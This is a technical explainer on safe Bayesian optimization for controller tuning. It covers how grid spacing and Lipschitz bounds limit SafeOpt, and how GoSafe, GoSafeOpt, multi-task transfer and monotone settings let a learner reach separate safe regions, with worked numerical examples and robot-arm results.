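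An overestimated $L$ has the same effect as a coarse grid, since only the product of $L$ and the spacing matters. If the user sets $L = 2$ where 1 would do, the grid has to be twice as fine. Tokmak and colleagues point out that even the true norm over the whole space may slow exploration unnecessarily, because functions tend to be least smooth in unsafe regions, which the learner never visits. They estimate separate norms in small cubes of the parameter space, and each cube can have its own finer grid. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) derives the limit on how fast $f$ can change from the RKHS norm, so the user has one fewer number to overestimate.

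In systems with state, a region can also be out of reach because there is no way back from it, like the states below the ledge in the four-state example. A finer grid does not help there, so the learner needs another route or a different starting point.

The user can refine the grid or reduce $\varepsilon$ without weakening the safety proof. Lowering $L$, $B$ or $b$ does weaken it, so that change needs a justification from outside the run, such as a physical model.

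### Checking a run that has stopped

One check is to compare the certified set with the optimistic set from GoOSE, which contains everything the learner might still certify if the readings turned out well. The learner has not finished while the optimistic set is larger, but once the two sets are equal, more measurements won't help under the current configuration. In the example with a spacing of 1, the sets become equal at setting 2 for all three functions, so this check can't show whether a valley or a coarse grid stopped the learner.

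The values at the edge of the certified set are more informative. At setting 2 the value is 0.6, which is 0.5 above $h + \varepsilon$, so the learner could certify a setting up to 0.5 units further away if the grid contained one. The user should therefore refine the grid. If the values at the edge remain close to $h$ on a fine grid, the cause is an unsafe valley or a very thin margin. With several parameters, the user has to check the whole edge, because the learner needs only one passage to expand beyond it.

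The user can also calculate how much there might be to gain. Just as $\tilde f$ gives the lowest possible value outside $R$, the highest possible value is

$$\min_{s \in R}\,\bigl[\,f(s) + L\,d(s,x)\,\bigr].$$

In a real run, the upper confidence bounds take the place of $f(s)$. In the first section's example, the best certified value is 5. Option 4 can be worth at most 4.5, so it doesn't matter whether it is safe. Option 7 could be worth up to 10.5, so the possible gain is large. If the user knows that no option can exceed 5.1, perhaps because of a physical limit, at most 0.1 is left to gain, so there is little point in looking further.

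A simulator can show whether separate safe regions are likely, because a simulated crash does no harm. In *GoSafeOpt*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) searched a full grid of two controller parameters for a simulated robot arm and found a second safe region that SafeOpt never reached. Such a grid search shows where to look, but it does not certify that any parameters are safe on the real robot.

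If the user knows another safe option, a second run on the real system can start there. Certifying is easier from high values to low ones. With a spacing of 1, $L = 1$ and $h = 0$, an option worth 1.5 can certify a neighbour worth 0.6, but the neighbour cannot certify it, so a run from the other side may find a connection that the first run missed. If the two certified sets stay apart and the values at both edges are close to $h$, an unsafe valley probably separates them.

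For systems with unknown dynamics, *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines the goal of safe exploration as an equilibrium between the feasible zone and the model. The feasible zone depends on how uncertain the model is, and the model can improve only with data from the feasible zone. The paper's algorithm, SEE, alternates between finding the largest feasible zone and the least uncertain model. At equilibrium, the learner can't expand the zone or improve the model any further under its assumptions, but a better region may still exist outside the zone.

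### Adding seeds or accepting failures

With a second seed at option 7, the learner in the first section's example can certify options 4 to 7, and the two seeds together cover the whole row. The proof still holds with the larger seed set. Such a seed is hard to find, though. Li and colleagues note that these algorithms become harder to use in practice because experts would have to supply safe data from several distinct regions. An expert who has only ever used one kind of setting may not know that a second region exists.

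Some methods cross the gap by accepting failures. In *GoSafe*, Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) mention one that explores outside the initial region until it reaches a fixed number of failures. Li and colleagues describe another, for narrow gaps where the safety function falls only slightly below the threshold.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* can also search separate regions, because it treats an option as safe if $\mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x) \ge h$. If the model is right, such an option is safe with probability at least $\alpha$, provided $\Phi(\beta) \le 1 - \alpha$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. For $\alpha = 30\%$, $\beta$ can be as high as 0.52, but for $\alpha = 90\%$ it must be $-1.28$ or lower, which turns the test back into a lower confidence bound. With any positive $\beta$, the guaranteed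 chance that a trial is safe is below 50%. The developers defend this for problems in which even random search would pick safe options a good share of the time.

### Stopping a trial before it does harm

In the proof, harm is unavoidable once the learner has picked an unsafe option. A robot controller, however, acts over time, so the learner can watch the robot and intervene. Baumann and colleagues use this to try controllers that the learner has not certified.

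The GoSafe algorithm first runs SafeOpt on the controller's settings, always from the same starting state. It then varies the starting state too, to learn which controllers are safe from which states. It tries an uncertified controller only after these two steps. If the system reaches the border of the states with known safe controllers, a controller known to be safe there takes over as the backup policy. If the trial ends without a switch, the new controller is safe and serves as a seed for SafeOpt in its own region. GoSafe may retry an interrupted controller later, once more states have known safe controllers.

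Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum with two gains to tune. It ran 20 trials with SafeOpt and 100 from varied starting states before searching for other regions. The backup policy ended most trials early during this search, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pendulum never fell. The method of Gelbart and colleagues found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe therefore needed well over 100 trials to find a small improvement without failures.

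GoSafe has to explore combinations of settings and starting states, which is impractical with more than about three state variables. Sukhija and colleagues removed this exploration in GoSafeOpt. Whenever a safe controller completes a trial, the algorithm stores the controller with every state measured during the trial. If the system's future depends only on its current state, the same controller is also safe from each of those states.

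During a trial with an uncertified controller, the program checks every newly measured state $x$. The trial may continue if some stored controller $\pi$ and state $z$ satisfy

$$\ell_n(\pi) \ \ge\ L_x\bigl(\lVert x - z\rVert + \Xi\bigr)$$

for every safety function, with a threshold of zero. Here $\ell_n(\pi)$ is the lower bound on the smallest safety value during a run with $\pi$, $L_x$ limits how fast this value changes with the state, and $\Xi$ is the furthest the state can move before the next measurement. If no stored pair passes, the learner switches to the controller with the largest remaining margin, $\ell_n(\pi) - L_x\lVert x - z\rVert$.

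Suppose there is one stored pair, with $\ell_n(\pi) = 0.5$, $L_x = 2$ and $\Xi = 0.05$. The trial may continue as long as the state is within 0.20 of $z$. If the state is 0.18 from $z$ at one measurement and 0.22 at the next, the backup takes over with a margin of at least $0.5 - 2 \times 0.22 = 0.06$. The margin can't be negative at the switch, because the state was within 0.20 of $z$ at the previous measurement and could be at most 0.25 away by the next.

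Sukhija and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every trial is safe. They also prove that the algorithm finds the best controller to within $\varepsilon$ if it can discover that controller. It can do so if some uncertified controller keeps the system close to stored states throughout its run and SafeOpt can reach the best controller from that one. They argue that these conditions often hold, because good controllers tend to pass through states similar to those that other safe controllers pass through.

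The proof doesn't apply to GoSafeOpt, but GoSafeOpt relies on more assumptions. The user must supply valid values for $L_x$ and $\Xi$, and safety must depend on the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. A limit on the total cost of a run doesn't qualify, because the costs before and after the switch to the backup could each be acceptable but together exceed the limit. The method also doesn't help when an action does harm at once, as an electrical pulse can. Some safe controllers remain out of reach too, because any controller that takes the system far from all stored states triggers the backup.

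### The robot-arm results

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka robot arm with seven joints. In the first simulated task, the arm had to reach a target, and the algorithms tuned two parameters in 20 runs of 200 trials. SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting controllers, which were already close to the best in their region. GoSafeOpt found the second region and came within 0.007 of the best value from the grid search. On average, 99.9% of its trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The failures happened while it was expanding a certified set as SafeOpt does, rather than during the jumps. SafeOpt might well have had similar failures if it had started in the second region.

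In the second simulated task, with four parameters, GoSafeOpt had no failures and did considerably better than a version of SafeOpt designed for larger numbers of parameters. The method of Gelbart and colleagues performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials.

On the real arm, the algorithms tuned three gains for following a path past a wall. Each algorithm had three runs of 50 trials, all safe. In one trial, an uncertified controller steered the arm towards the wall until the backup policy pulled it away. GoSafeOpt's final controller followed the path better than both SafeOpt's and the manufacturer's. GoSafeOpt chose the highest gain allowed in two of the three directions. The researchers could not establish that this task has separate safe regions, so the jumps may have been a faster way through a single region.

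These tests used a simplified switching rule with fixed distances, which no longer guarantees finding the best controller. The researchers chose the distances using the simulator, then adjusted them in controlled trials on the real arm. The timing of the jumps also matters. In a small simulated problem with two safe regions, the learner progressed faster with five SafeOpt trials before each search for new regions than with ten. With only one trial, it had too few backups and got stuck at a poor setting.

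Other methods rely on similar safeguards. Wendl and colleagues use a prior policy, and MASE, a 2023 method they describe, assumes that an emergency stop is available in every state.

### Using data from a related task

Li and colleagues cross the gap using data from an earlier task, such as a simulation or a previous machine of the same type. One Gaussian process models both tasks and how strongly they are correlated. Data from a simulator can include unsafe settings.

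This can certify a distant option. Suppose both functions have a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and their values at the same option have correlation $c$. If the earlier task had the value $v$ at some option, the new task's value there has a predicted mean of $cv$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. With $b = 2$ and $h = 0$, the option passes the model certificate if $cv \ge 2\sqrt{1-c^2}$.

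| Correlation between the tasks | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value needed in the earlier task | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.28 |

This condition doesn't depend on the distance to the seed set, so the learner can jump across a valley of any width. The learner needs a few safe measurements on the new system to start with, but it doesn't need measurements from every region.

This goes beyond what the proof allows, because the earlier task provides evidence about options the learner has never tried. The learner must assume that the correlation is the same everywhere, although its first measurements of the new system all come from around the seed. If a simulator is accurate only near the seed, the model may certify an unsafe option. Li and colleagues report that their method needed less data than existing ones and explored several separate safe regions. They aimed to learn an accurate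 model over the safe region rather than to find the best option.

A large amount of data from the earlier task would normally slow the Gaussian process, so Li and colleagues calculate the part that depends only on that task once, in advance.

### When less is always safer

In some problems, the user knows that lowering one setting never makes a trial more dangerous. Suppose that voltage is such a setting for a clinic choosing among electrode patterns, and that zero volts is safe for every pattern. Pattern A is safe up to 4 volts, B up to 1 volt and C up to 5 volts. A learner that stays at 3 volts can't safely go from A to C by way of B, because B is unsafe at that voltage. But it can start pattern C at zero volts and raise the voltage step by step, since each setting along this path is at least as safe as the one it leads to.

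The learner also saves trials because certifying 3 volts for a pattern certifies all lower voltages for it. Sarikhani and colleagues' system for deep brain stimulation also started at a low dose and increased it.

This does not contradict the proof, because the zero setting gives every pattern a safe seed, and the assumption that lower is safer rules out an unsafe stretch between zero and any higher safe setting. The steps between settings still have to be small enough for the learner to certify the next setting, and a setting that is safe by less than $\varepsilon$ may remain out of reach. The user also has to be sure that zero is safe and that lower is safer. Both assumptions fail for the control gains of a drone, which can't stay in the air with all its gains at zero.
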